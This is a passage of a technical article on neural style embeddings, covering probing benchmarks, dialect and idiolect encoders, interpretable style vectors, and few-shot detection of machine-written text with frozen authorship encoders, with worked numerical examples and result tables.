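A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a linguistic feature of a text, such as its average sentence length or its share of pronouns, from the text's vector alone. The researcher freezes the encoder, computes vectors for several thousand texts and trains the probe on some of them. If the probe predicts the feature for new texts better than chance, the vector must contain information about that feature or something correlated with it.

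For the *STEB* benchmark, Rivera Soto and colleagues probed for 46 features of reviews, blogs, Reddit comments and Stack Exchange posts. Twelve features concern words and characters, such as the number of syllables or punctuation marks. The other 34 are counts of parts of speech, such as nouns and pronouns. For each feature, the researchers sorted the texts into five equal groups, from the lowest fifth to the highest. Given a vector v, a linear probe computes a score for each group k and picks the group with the highest score:

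scoreₖ = wₖ · v + bₖ

Training sets the weights wₖ and bₖ, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. (The paper's main text describes this linear probe, but its appendix describes a small neural network, which could also find information that a linear probe misses.)

A successful probe shows that the information is in the vector, but not that it affects the similarity between two vectors. Suppose an encoder gives texts with short sentences the vector (0.5, 0.01) and texts with long sentences the vector (0.5, 0.03). A probe can separate them perfectly using the second number, but their cosine similarity is above 0.999, so comparing the texts by similarity would miss the difference. A failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because the vector may encode it nonlinearly.

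To find out whether an encoder uses a feature, one has to change the feature and measure the effect. In an example from a survey by Wegmann and colleagues, Jian Zhu and David Jurgens shuffled texts to destroy their syntax and discourse structure, then measured how much worse an encoder did at tasks involving style.

### What author training may lose

The table gives the percentage of texts that the probes placed in the right fifth, averaged over the features.

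| Vector | Type | Correct fifth |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | General language model | 61.3 |
| StyleDistance | Style | 57.9 |
| N-grams | Counts | 55.7 |
| LUAR-CRUD | Style | 53.8 |
| Stylometric features | Counts | 53.3 |
| CISR | Style | 52.5 |
| MSR | Style | 51.0 |
| STAR | Style | 49.9 |
| E5-large | Semantic | 49.0 |

RoBERTa, which has no training in style or authorship, scores higher than every style encoder. CISR, which began as a RoBERTa model and was then trained for style, scores nine points lower than RoBERTa. Rivera Soto and colleagues conclude that training for style can make an encoder less sensitive to linguistic features, and suggest continuing the original language-model training alongside the style training.

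Wegmann and colleagues suggest that training an encoder to recognize authors makes it unlearn features that vary within one person's writing, such as formality. StyleDistance probably loses less of this information because half of its training consists of telling sentences apart by 40 named features.

Some of the information that author training discards may not help identify authors. The probed features are counts rather than rates, so nearly all of them increase with the length of the text, and a vector that encoded little besides length could score quite well on the probes. Length is a poor guide to authorship, since the same person may use three adjectives in a short comment and thirty in a long one.

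The scores are also a poor guide to how much information a vector holds. The stylometric vector uses surface and part-of-speech features from the same software that produced the correct answers, so it should nearly contain those answers, yet its probes are right only 53.3% of the time. A difference of a few points between two encoders may reflect how easily a probe can extract the information. Still, RoBERTa also leads on a broader measure that adds direct comparisons of sentences, for example with and without contractions. It scores 78.0, against 74.0 for StyleDistance, 70.5 for LUAR-MUD and 65.9 for CISR.

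### Register, genre, period, dialect and demographic group

Broader kinds of style are more useful to most people than counts of adjectives. *STEB* divides them into six objects of study. The datasets behind the first five are:

- *Genre*: web pages in 38 categories, a second web collection with nine, American English texts in 19 genres including e-mail, jokes and debate transcripts, and a mixed collection with tweets, poetry, song lyrics and the Bible.
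- *Register*: pairs of formal and informal or simple and complex sentences, tweets and text messages that GPT-5 mini rewrote in four increasingly formal versions, news articles at three reading levels, simplified Wikipedia sentences, and polite and impolite requests from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. One dataset also covers sarcasm and offensive language.
- *Period*: eight translations of the Bible, letters from 1680 to 1800, and Shakespeare's lines with modern paraphrases.
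- *Demographic group*: blogs by age and gender, English exams by native language, and short stories labelled with facts about their writers, such as education and politics.
- *Dialect*: example sentences from 53 varieties of English, tweets in African American English with standard versions, and test questions translated into five dialects.

The sixth, idiolect, combines 29 datasets on authorship verification and retrieval.

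| Encoder | Genre | Register | Period | Demographic | Dialect | Idiolect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 68.7 | 39.8 | 47.3 | 41.0 | 49.4 | 72.2 | 53.1 |
| LUAR-MUD | 66.7 | 38.7 | 42.1 | 35.5 | 44.3 | 76.1 | 50.6 |
| StyleDistance | 62.8 | 40.0 | 46.2 | 33.7 | 56.9 | 60.0 | 49.9 |
| LUAR-CRUD | 65.8 | 38.1 | 41.3 | 35.3 | 41.5 | 77.0 | 49.9 |
| MSR | 66.4 | 39.1 | 42.0 | 37.1 | 41.5 | 68.7 | 49.1 |
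| CISR | 62.4 | 36.1 | 41.5 | 33.0 | 54.8 | 58.7 | 47.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 63.8 | 42.5 | 45.9 | 32.8 | 40.2 | 59.8 | 47.5 |
| E5-large (semantic) | 57.6 | 37.7 | 40.8 | 31.4 | 22.2 | 58.5 | 41.4 |

The scores can be compared down a column but not across a row, because the columns use different measures. Random guessing gets about 0 on clustering and 50 on AUROC, so a score of 40 for register isn't necessarily worse than 57 for dialect.

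LUAR is best at recognising individuals, as expected from its training. STAR has the best average, which fits the earlier suggestion that its varied sources help. But it leads LUAR-MUD by only 2.5 points, mainly because of its results on period, dialect and demographic group, which have three datasets each. Some of these datasets are tiny, such as the one for recognising writers' ages from their stories, which has 150 texts. STAR was also trained partly on blogs, which may help it with the blog data.

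StyleDistance leads on dialect, with CISR close behind, and the semantic encoder E5 does very badly. Two of the three dialect datasets contain the same sentences in several dialects. An encoder that responds mainly to content tends to group each sentence with its translations, so controlling for content probably explains much of this result. A language model wrote the translated test questions after seeing examples from native speakers, so an encoder that does well on them may be recognising the model's imitation of Jamaican or Indian English.

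A simple count of function words scores 43.6 on period, ahead of both versions of LUAR. Ordinary language models also do well on genre. BERT, an older model related to RoBERTa, scores 66.2, about the same as LUAR. Training on a million authors seems to add very little to the information about genre or period that a language model already encodes.

### Why author-trained encoders pick up register

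*STEB* uses "register" to mean only formality, complexity and politeness. It puts news reports, legal writing and chat under genre, though these are registers in the usual linguistic sense. The distinction matters because the style encoders look much better on genre. STAR beats E5 by 11 points on genre but by only two on register, where RoBERTa beats them all.

An encoder trained to match two texts by the same author also picks up register, because most training examples come from a single platform, and people tend to use it in much the same way from month to month. For example, one Reddit user mostly answers questions about tax law, while another mostly jokes about football. A randomly chosen text by a different author will often differ in register from the anchor text, so register helps the encoder identify the match. Grieve's theory of authorship methods would also predict this.

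CISR is a useful check on this explanation. Its non-matches come from the same conversation as the anchor, where people tend to write with similar formality, so register should help it less. CISR does in fact have the lowest register score in the table, and it is six points below RoBERTa, the model it started from. StyleDistance learned about formality and politeness directly, and it scores 40.0. (Its score has a small advantage, because one of the seven register datasets is its own training data.)

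Much of the sensitivity to register may therefore come from the original language model, and author training may remove part of it. If so, RoBERTa would be a better starting point for sorting texts by formality than an encoder that is good at identifying authors.

### Native language and the word "idiolect"

Wegmann and colleagues used LUAR to encode essays written for the TOEFL, a test of academic English, by native speakers of 11 other languages. When they plotted the vectors in two dimensions, the essays grouped by the writer's native language, although nobody had trained LUAR to recognise native languages.

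The training method explains how this can happen. Suppose one Reddit user in 500 is a native speaker of Korean (an invented figure). When a LUAR training batch includes such a user, there is a 78% chance that none of the other 127 authors is a native Korean speaker. Any trace of Korean in the user's English, such as missing articles, then helps the encoder pick out the match, just as the word "bonsai" did for the bonsai grower. The encoder would need more personal features only if the batch contained several Korean speakers.

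The plot exaggerates how clearly native language shows in one person's writing, because each point represents five essays by randomly chosen writers with the same native language. Combining the essays tends to cancel out individual habits and keep what the writers have in common. The plot also has no accuracy figure.

There is good reason to distrust the term "idiolectal", which researchers often apply to LUAR's vectors because its training labels are individuals. The encoder may still rely on habits that those individuals share with a group. For example, two Korean speakers may get similar vectors because they make the same kinds of mistakes in English, and someone could wrongly treat that similarity as evidence of authorship. Wegmann and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they want to represent and choose non-matching pairs accordingly. To represent individuals, for example,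 they could pair different authors from the same social group.

### Training on individuals and communities together

*IDIOLEX* takes the opposite approach and deliberately includes the group in its training for Spanish and Arabic. It uses "idiolect" to cover dialect, register and personal style together. This is closer to the word's original meaning than it sounds, because Bernard Bloch, who coined it in 1948, applied it to one speaker talking to one other person at one time. The same person would therefore have one idiolect with a friend and another with a client.

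The training data are sentences from Reddit communities for particular regions. Each pair of sentences gets a proximity score r: 3 if they come from the same comment, 2 if they have the same author, 1 if they come from the same dialect community and 0 otherwise. The encoder then compares two sentences, i and j, with an anchor. Let sᵢ and sⱼ be their cosine similarities to it, and let λ be a margin that rises from 0 to 0.5 during training:

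loss = max(0, λ − (rᵢ − rⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Suppose sentence i has the same author as the anchor and a similarity to it of 0.6, while sentence j comes from another dialect community and has a similarity of 0.4. With a margin of 0.5, the loss is 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1, and it reaches zero when the similarities are 0.25 apart. If j comes from the anchor's own dialect community, the similarities have to be 0.5 apart. The formula therefore requires a wider gap between neighbouring levels of the hierarchy than between distant ones, which is slightly odd.

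A weakness of this ranking is that sentences from the same comment usually share a topic, and members of a regional community often discuss the same places. A second stage of training therefore adds features from textbooks on Spanish and Arabic dialects. GPT-5 mini marks which features each sentence contains, and the encoder learns to predict them and to give sentences with similar features similar vectors.

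One collection of Arabic sentences includes versions of each sentence in the dialects of 25 cities and in Modern Standard Arabic. When versions of the same sentence were compared, their style vectors were most similar on average for pairs from different cities in one country, followed by pairs from the same dialect region and then pairs from different regions. Topic can't explain this pattern, because the paired sentences have the same meaning.

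Frozen vectors were less reliable for identifying a dialect outright. With a simple classifier on top, they reached an F1 score of 0.85 for Spanish, compared with 0.80 for a BERT model trained fully on the task. For Arabic, with 26 options, they scored 0.43 and BERT scored 0.56. Training the whole encoder on the Arabic task and adding word counts raised its score to 0.66, about the same as a 2019 system with hand-designed features (0.67).

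The vectors also helped identify individual authors. In a Spanish test of attributing single sentences to their authors, the frozen version was right 31% of the time, compared with 28% for the fully trained BERT. Both accuracies are too low for practical use, but single sentences are extremely hard to attribute.

### A French experiment with a fixed topic

*Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) tried to separate authors from topics using literature. It starts with 96 short texts by Stéphane Tufféry that tell the same story, a bus journey in Paris, in different styles. GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash each rewrote all 96 in the styles of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar, producing 864 imitations. The comparison texts are 96 passages from one book by each author. The study encoded all the texts with 13 general-purpose models rather than style encoders, so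 it tests how much style ordinary embeddings contain.

A separate classifier based on character n-grams identified the right author for 97% of new human-written passages and the intended author for 66% of the imitations, compared with 33% for guessing. Mistral's imitations were the most recognisable at 76%, followed by Gemini's at 67% and GPT-4o's at 56%.

The study then measured how widely each group of vectors spreads around its average and compared this spread with features such as sentence length, parts of speech, vocabulary variety and the number of names. It concluded that embeddings reliably capture features of an author's style, and that these features are still detectable after a language model rewrites the text, as are patterns specific to the model.

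The design is good, but this conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The study measures distances after reducing the vectors to two dimensions, which can distort those distances, and correlations between spread and style don't show that style caused the spread. In the plot, passages by each human author form a tight group. The study argues that topic can't explain this because each author's passages cover various topics, but passages from one novel also share a narrator, characters and a setting, which might explain the grouping. The imitations avoid this problem because they all describe the same bus journey. They overlap heavily in the plot, though the imitations of Céline are partly separate, so style seems to have a real but small effect on the vectors when the topic is fixed.

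The study also groups the texts automatically into three clusters and compares these with the three sets of texts (Tufféry, the other human authors and the imitations), reporting an average purity of 0.66. This figure is hard to interpret because the imitations make up 69% of all the texts, so a single cluster containing everything would score 0.69 on the usual definition of purity.

### Vectors with named dimensions

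Probes and plots show what a whole collection of vectors encodes, but an investigator comparing two texts needs to know why their two vectors are similar. The simplest solution is to build vectors in which each dimension corresponds to a named feature.

LISA is such a vector. Patel, Rao and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Learning Interpretable Style Embeddings via Prompting LLMs*. Each of its 768 numbers lies between 0 and 1 and gives the estimated probability that a statement such as "The author is using an emoji" is true of the text. The researchers built it in four steps:

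1. They gave GPT-3 10,000 Reddit posts and 93 prompts, most of them about one feature each, such as figurative language or repeated words. A second prompt turned the answers into short statements about the author. This produced about 1.3 million different statements.
2. They trained a smaller model to judge whether a given statement applies to a given text.
3. They selected 768 statements, leaving out near-duplicates and those that applied to very few or very many authors.
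4. They trained a final model to produce all 768 numbers at once.

One can break a LISA-based similarity score down into contributions from named features. One can also score each sentence separately to find the one responsible, for example the sentence ending with a smiley in a long post.

The numbers are only useful if each one measures the feature it is named after. Patel and colleagues tested the model from the second step against human judgments from 21 datasets. The average rank correlation was 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The correlation was highest for positive or negative sentiment in restaurant reviews (0.79), which many linguists wouldn't call style. For informal language, it was 0.60 on one dataset and 0.20 on another. For simple language and incorrect grammar, it was below 0.1.

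In an inspection of LISA's 20 highest-scoring statements for each of 100 texts, about 10% of the statements were plainly wrong and 6% reflected accidental associations. For one gaming post that ends in a long "WOOOO", LISA correctly identifies an elongated word but also reports two exclamation marks where there are none. It had apparently learned to link exclamation marks with excitement. A further 2% of the statements confused content with style, for instance by describing an author as cautious because the text contained the word "caution". Of LISA's dimensions, 3% describe content.

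LISA is also much less accurate than LUAR-MUD, with a mean reciprocal rank of 43.0 against 75.7 on the *STEB* retrieval task. The researchers accept that LISA's fixed list of 768 features can't include every rare word or phrase that might identify someone. A forensic expert would therefore have to choose between a strong result that is hard to explain and a weaker one whose explanation is sometimes false.

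### Describing what an existing vector contains

LISA's dimension names don't explain vectors from other encoders, such as LUAR or CISR. In 2025, Milad Alshomary and colleagues addressed this problem with a method that finds representative points in an existing encoder's space and has a language model describe the style of texts near them. A user can then see why the encoder groups certain authors together.

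Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, object that the language model writes such descriptions after reading the texts, so it may mention sarcasm because the texts are sarcastic, even if the encoder ignores sarcasm. They make the same criticism of LISA, but it applies less well there because LISA's numbers are the vector, with no hidden representation behind them. One reasonable test of a region's description is whether a person given only the description can predict which new texts the encoder will place in that region.

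Most encoders build their vector from the last layer, although earlier layers also hold linguistic information. Wegmann and colleagues cite a second 2025 paper by Alshomary and colleagues that uses all the layers, and note that this may improve performance. That paper also probes the vectors for word structure and syntax. *IDIOLEX* likewise learns how much weight to give each layer. If using the earlier layers improved accuracy, that would show they contain something useful, but the user would still need probes or other means to find out what.

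Kim and Jurgens' own method takes only the vector as input and translates it into an instruction for a language model. To train the translator, they compiled 1,010 features of style, such as "Use short, punchy words" and "Use antithesis for effect". They combined one to ten of these into a prompt and had three language models answer real questions from the internet in that style. This produced 1.8 million answers for which the correct description was known.

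The translator, or decoder, is a frozen language model with a small trainable network in front of it. This network converts an answer's style vector into 20 token vectors, from which the language model generates a guess at the prompt that produced the answer. The style vectors come from an encoder that Kim and Jurgens trained on author labels, following Fincke and Boschee's approach.

They tested the decoder in three ways:

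- *Recovering the prompt.* The recovered prompts matched the originals much better than descriptions by a language model that had read the answer itself. Word overlap was 76% higher, and the score from another language model acting as judge was 43% higher.
- *Reproducing the style.* A language model answered a new question using the recovered prompt. The new answer's vector was 13% closer to the original than with competing methods.
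- *Reproducing human style.* Here the original was written by a person, so no correct prompt existed. The improvement was 26%.

The first test favours the decoder because it has learned the wording of the 1,010 features, while its competitors have to use their own wording. Some competitors did worse than a prompt drawn at random from the dataset, which suggests that the scores depend on phrasing as well as on the accuracy of the description.

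The other two tests are more convincing, because a description that omits most of what the vector represents shouldn't be able to reproduce the vector. They measure closeness with the same encoder that the decoder is meant to explain, but the advantage remained when Kim and Jurgens measured it with LUAR and StyleDistance instead. The results may still not be close to the original, even though they are closer than those of competing methods, and the decoder can only describe habits that its list of features covers in some form. If the commuter's most distinctive habit is writing "w/o", the nearest available description may be something like informal abbreviations.

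The decoder also can't show whether a vector encodes topic. Kim and Jurgens inspected a sample of the recovered prompts and found no trace of the texts' content. But every prompt in the training data describes style, so the decoder would output a list of stylistic features even for a vector that mostly encoded topic.

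## Detecting machine-written text with a frozen encoder

An encoder trained on human writers can treat a language model as another author. If the model's style is consistent, as a person's is, its texts should end up close together in the vector space, even though the encoder wasn't trained on them. Anyone with a few texts by the model can then check whether a new text lies near them.

### Scoring a text against a few examples

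Suppose a teacher wants to know whether an essay came from a particular chatbot. The teacher gives the chatbot the same assignment several times, and its answers form the *support set*. (Essays that students have already handed in will also do, if invented facts or similar signs have given them away.) Let f(x) be the vector that the frozen encoder computes for text x. The simplest detector works as follows:

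1. Encode the n support texts.
2. Average their vectors to get the *centroid*: c = [f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)] / n
3. Encode the new text q and compare it with the centroid: score(q) = cos(c, f(q))
4. Flag the text if its score exceeds a threshold.

For example, an encoder with two dimensions might give two support texts the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Their centroid is (0.7, 0.7), which has a length of 0.99. An essay with the vector (0.6, 0.8) scores (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8)/0.99, or 0.99. An essay with the vector (0.96, −0.28) scores (0.7 × 0.96 − 0.7 × 0.28)/0.99, or 0.48. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector flags the first essay and passes the second.

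The teacher needs human essays of the same kind, preferably hundreds, to choose a threshold, because the support set doesn't determine one. If 1% of these essays score above the threshold, the detector should wrongly flag about 1% of similar human essays in future.

Because all the vectors here have length 1, the score is the new text's average similarity to the support texts, divided by the length of the centroid. For example, the second essay has similarities of 0.6 and 0.352 to the two support texts. These average 0.476, and dividing by 0.99 gives 0.48 again. With a single support set, ranking essays by centroid score therefore gives the same order as ranking by average similarity.

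To look for several models at once, the detector keeps a centroid for each of them, c₁ to cₘ, and uses the highest similarity:

score(q) = max[cos(c₁, f(q)), …, cos(cₘ, f(q))]

Suppose a second chatbot has its centroid at (0.6, −0.8). The second essay's similarity to that centroid is 0.80, so the detector now flags that essay, which it passed before.

A *k-nearest-neighbour* detector keeps every stored vector instead of averaging. It stores human as well as machine-written texts, finds the k stored texts most similar to the new one, and counts how many of them a machine wrote:

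score(q) = (machine-written texts among the k nearest) / k

The next table adds two human texts to the example.

| Stored text | Writer | Similarity to first essay | Similarity to second essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | Machine | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Machine | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| (1, 0) | Human | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| (0.28, −0.96) | Human | −0.60 | 0.54 |

With k = 3, the first essay has two machine-written neighbours and scores 0.67, while the second has one and scores 0.33.

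Keeping all the vectors helps if a chatbot writes in two very different styles, because the centroid would lie between them and match neither. But this method needs more examples, including human-written ones. Rivera Soto and colleagues tried it in their 2026 paper on LUSR, storing about 319,000 labelled texts and choosing k by testing values from 1 to 100 on separate texts.

Researchers call these detectors *non-parametric* because the last step, averaging examples into a centroid or storing them for nearest-neighbour comparison, fits no new weights. The encoder does have learned weights. The Reddit version of LUAR has 82 million, learned from the comments of five million people. Someone also has to choose the threshold and, for nearest neighbours, the value of k.

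### The 2024 study

Rivera Soto and colleagues introduced this use of style encoders in *Few-Shot Detection*. Most detectors at the time were classifiers trained on the output of particular language models and tended to fail on text from new models. Others needed word probabilities from the model that might have written the text, and companies often don't release those probabilities. The researchers wanted a detector that could identify a new model's text from a handful of examples.

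The encoders tested were CISR and three versions of LUAR. The first version was trained only on Reddit comments, the second also on Twitter and Stack Exchange, and the third had extra training on political posts by people and older language models. None had been trained on output from the language models in the test or on the kinds of text it used.

Some of the test texts were Amazon reviews. The researchers showed a language model a real review and asked for another in the same author's style, so that the machine-written reviews would vary as much as possible. The other texts came from M4, a public collection in which ChatGPT and several other models write peer reviews, how-to guides, Wikipedia articles and abstracts for scientific papers. The researchers cut each text at the last sentence boundary before its 128th token.

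They then grouped the texts into episodes of N texts by the same person or model. Each machine-written episode served in turn as the support set, and the detector had to pick out the other episodes by that model from the human ones. The new texts therefore also came in groups of N. With N = 5, the detector compared five known texts with five new ones from a single source, and the new texts totaled up to 640 tokens. A teacher could get that much text by dividing an essay into passages, but a moderator looking at a single tweet would have too little.

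Two of the competing methods needed machine-written text for training. The researchers produced it by having GPT-2 and OPT, two older, freely available models, continue posts from two political forums on Reddit. They used two sizes of each model. The human examples came from the same forums, and all the texts were of similar length. Without these controls, a detector might learn that people write shorter posts or discuss other subjects. Controlling for length mattered much more than controlling for topic. One method scored an AUROC(1) of 84.4 on Amazon reviews with both controls, 76.9 with only the topic control, and 76.5 with neither.

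The table gives the AUROC(1) in the main test, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Source of training | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | Reddit | 86.8 | 95.8 |
| LUAR | Reddit, Twitter, Stack Exchange | 88.6 | 96.8 |
| LUAR | Reddit, then human and machine posts on politics | 87.7 | 94.0 |
| CISR | Reddit | 83.9 | 93.3 |
| ProtoNet | Human and machine posts on politics | 87.1 | 94.8 |
| MAML | Human and machine posts on politics | 66.2 | 68.5 |
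| SBERT | Sentence meaning | 62.1 | 71.6 |
| LogRank | GPT-2's word predictions | 76.4 | 77.5 |

LUAR trained only on human authors could still detect text written by language models. Adding machine-written text to its training improved detection slightly with five texts and worsened it with ten. SBERT performed far worse, so the subject of the texts can't explain much of the result.

ProtoNet (prototypical network) also compares texts with centroids, but its encoder was trained on machine-written text. It does about as well as LUAR here. Rivera Soto and colleagues say their approach outperforms all the others, which is true of the version of LUAR trained on three sources. The Reddit version is 0.3 points behind ProtoNet with five texts and one point ahead with ten. The case for style encoders is stronger when the detector has to look for several models at once. In that setting, for example,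 LUAR scored 85.1 on peer reviews with five texts, while ProtoNet scored 49.8, no better than guessing.

MAML, by contrast, adjusts its weights to fit each new support set. It scored about 20 points lower than ProtoNet, although both had the same training data. The researchers suggest that MAML overfits the few examples and that its 512-token input limit also hurts its performance. This result supports leaving the encoder frozen when there are only five or ten examples.

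A further experiment shows how much the last step matters. The researchers trained a small classifier on top of the frozen Reddit version of LUAR, using the political posts by people, GPT-2 and OPT. It scored 85.5 on new posts from the same sources but only 54.0 on posts by newer models such as ChatGPT and Llama-2. The vectors evidently contain enough information to detect newer models, given LUAR's results in the main test, but a boundary learned from older models didn't carry over. (The test texts differed, so the size of the drop isn't exact.)

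### Differences between kinds of text

Results varied widely between sources. These are the scores for the Reddit version of LUAR and for CISR when looking for one model:

| Source | LUAR, N = 5 | LUAR, N = 10 | CISR, N = 5 | CISR, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Scientific abstracts | 89.4 | 98.4 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Peer reviews | 91.6 | 94.6 | 81.9 | 94.6 |
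| How-to guides | 86.1 | 96.4 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| Wikipedia | 70.5 | 86.7 | 75.3 | 91.9 |

Despite the high average, LUAR with five texts catches only about 40% of machine-written episodes on Wikipedia at false-positive rates up to 1%. Wikipedia articles are impersonal and often have many authors, so the human versions may show few personal habits that set them apart. CISR's near-perfect score on abstracts is surprising because its training discourages the use of topic. Formatting differences could explain the score, since CISR responds strongly to details such as the type of apostrophe, but the study doesn't test this.

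The researchers also cut the texts to at most 32 tokens each. With ten such texts, LUAR scored 90.9, higher than with five texts of up to 128 tokens. Its ordinary AUROC was 98.8. LUAR suits this setting because it was trained on excerpts of 32 tokens. But SBERT also scored higher with ten short texts than with ten longer ones (80.9 against 71.6), which is odd if only the amount of evidence changed. A short excerpt usually contains only the opening sentence, and language models may open their texts in particularly predictable ways.

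Sometimes an investigator has texts that are clearly machine-written but doesn't know which models wrote them. To simulate this, the researchers drew support sets at random from all the models. With N = 2, CISR scored 77.9, the Reddit version of LUAR 75.9, and ProtoNet 52.4. CISR may have an advantage because it encodes each text separately, whereas each of LUAR's training episodes had a single author.

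### The June 2026 results

LUSR, the encoder that learns style by helping to undo paraphrases, outperformed all of these encoders. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested it on M4 and the Amazon reviews, with texts by nine language models, and drew 1,000 random support sets for each model and kind of text. The table gives the AUROC(1) with one and five examples per model. "One target" means the detector looks for a single known model, and "several targets" means it looks for every model with texts of that kind.

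| Encoder | One target, 1 example | One target, 5 examples | Several targets, 1 example | Several targets, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUSR | 69 | 96 | 67 | 93 |
| LUAR (Reddit) | 60 | 87 | 60 | 82 |
| LUAR (three sources) | 60 | 89 | 60 | 83 |
| LUAR (with machine text) | 61 | 88 | 58 | 82 |
| CISR | 58 | 84 | 58 | 81 |
| ProtoNet | 61 | 87 | 55 | 64 |
| SBERT | 52 | 62 | 50 | 57 |

With five examples of one target, LUSR catches about 92% of machine-written texts on average at false-positive rates up to 1%. The LUAR versions catch 74% to 78%, and SBERT catches 24%. With one example, LUSR catches 38% and LUAR about 20%.

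The meaning of "five examples" is not entirely clear. The paper describes each new text as a single sample, but its five-example scores for the older encoders match, after rounding, the 2024 scores, which were measured on new texts in groups of five. Its paraphrasing test also refers to "query episodes". The score of 96 therefore probably applies to five new texts from the same source, in which case some of the improvement from 69 to 96 comes from having more text to judge. The score would probably be lower for someone with five examples and only one short post to check.

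LUSR detects machine-written text better than LUAR, although LUAR is better at authorship verification. Their training probably explains this. LUAR learns to distinguish one person from another, while LUSR learns to distinguish a person's text from a language model's paraphrase of it, which is close to what a detector has to do.

Looking for several models at once is harder because a human text has more centroids that it might happen to resemble. Suppose 1% of human texts score above the threshold for any one model. With nine models, if these false positives were independent, 1 − 0.99⁹, or 8.6%, of human texts would score above at least one threshold. The real increase is smaller because models often resemble each other. But the detector still needs a higher threshold to keep false positives at 1%, so it misses more machine-written text. With five examples, LUSR loses three points this way,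 compared with five or six for LUAR and 23 for ProtoNet.

The language models in M4 date from 2023 or earlier, so these scores are more useful for comparing encoders than for predicting how much of a current chatbot's text a detector would catch.

### Why a few examples can be enough

The method needs few examples if a model's texts lie close together. Each support vector can be written as m + eᵢ, where m is the model's typical style and eᵢ is the deviation of one text. Averaging n vectors leaves m unchanged, but if the deviations are independent, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With five texts, it is about 45% as large as with one. If a model's texts deviate little, a few of them are enough for an accurate centroid, and new texts by the model will be near it. Human texts should mostly be further away if they spread widely.

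*Human Texts Are Outliers* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured this spread as average cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. It used DeepFake, a collection of ordinary texts, and RAID, which includes texts altered to fool detectors.

| Collection | Between machine texts | Between human texts | Between human and machine texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFake | 0.30 | 0.47 | 1.60 |
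| RAID | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Human texts are more spread out than machine texts in both collections. In RAID, a human text is on average closer to a machine text than to another human text. A centroid of human writing would be of little use there, which is a good reason to build the support set from machine-written examples.

Zeng and colleagues used a RoBERTa encoder with contrastive training. A distance of 1.60 means an average cosine similarity of −0.60, so human and machine texts point in largely opposite directions. A separation this large suggests that the training pushed the two groups apart, so these distances don't show that machine text naturally forms a tight cluster. An encoder trained only on human authors would be a fairer test.

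They also give a theoretical reason why an ordinary classifier may struggle with the variety of human writing. Let D be the chi-squared divergence between the human texts in the training data and human writing in general, and let p be the share of texts that are human. For any small number Δ, there is a classifier whose loss on the training distribution is within Δ of the best possible, but whose loss in the real world exceeds the best possible by more than

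0.9 × p × (D + 1) × Δ

Suppose the training texts cover a part of human writing that makes up 1% of the whole. Then D + 1 is 100, and if half the texts are human, the excess is more than 45Δ. A classifier can therefore perform almost perfectly in training but much worse on unfamiliar human writing. The theorem proves only that such a classifier exists, and training might well find a better one.

### The grammar of machine text

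Counting grammatical features, which doesn't require an encoder, gives better evidence for a distinct machine style. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six language models about the first 500 words of a human text and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. They used 66 features from Biber's work on register to compare the models' text with what the author had written next. Their main collection has 8,290 texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs, podcasts and film scripts.

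The models with instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, shared a dense style full of nouns. GPT-4o, for example, used present participial clauses ("she repotted the juniper, *easing its roots apart*") 5.3 times as often as the human authors, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 2.1 times as often. Some individual words were even more distinctive. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts.

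Instruction tuning seems to be the main cause. Two of the models were versions of Llama 3 without it, and their grammar was much closer to human writing. Larger models didn't write noticeably more like humans than smaller ones. Reinhart and colleagues can't say which part of instruction tuning has this effect, because companies don't publish enough about how they tune their models.

A difference in average rates shows that machine text differs from human text on average, not that it is less varied. But the models wrote this way across registers, even with 500 words of the author's own text to follow, while the human authors adapted to the register. "Tapestry" is unremarkable in a novel but stands out in a news report or a television script. Both the difference in averages and the lack of adaptation should help a style encoder detect machine text.

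Other studies find similar habits. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with language models contained 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays by people. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people use a larger vocabulary and vary their phrases more than language models do. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in its larger machine-written collection and 870 times in the human one.

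If machine text has a dense, informational style in every register, it should be hardest to recognise where people also write that way. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) provides a test of this with 600 texts from Reinhart and colleagues' collection. The reference is the human-written opening of a text, t, which the detector compares with two continuations, a and b, one by the same author and one by a machine. Using CISR as the encoder f, the detector chooses a as the author's own if cos(f(t), f(a)) > cos(f(t), f(b)), and b otherwise. It needs no threshold because exactly one continuation is human, and guessing would be right half the time.

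| Register | Correct against GPT-4o (%) | Correct against Llama 3 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Podcasts | 100 | 100 |
| Film and television scripts | 95 | 88 |
| Blogs | 85 | 85 |
| News | 84 | 88 |
| Fiction | 70 | 67 |
| Academic articles | 55 | 55 |

The order mostly fits this explanation. Podcasts and scripts are least like the models' usual style, and academic articles are most like it. With 100 texts per register, 55% is indistinguishable from guessing. The perfect score on podcasts may be partly due to how people transcribe speech, which a model continuing the text might not reproduce. Academic text isn't always hard for CISR, which did extremely well on scientific abstracts when it had machine-written examples to compare with.

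### Whether the clusters will last

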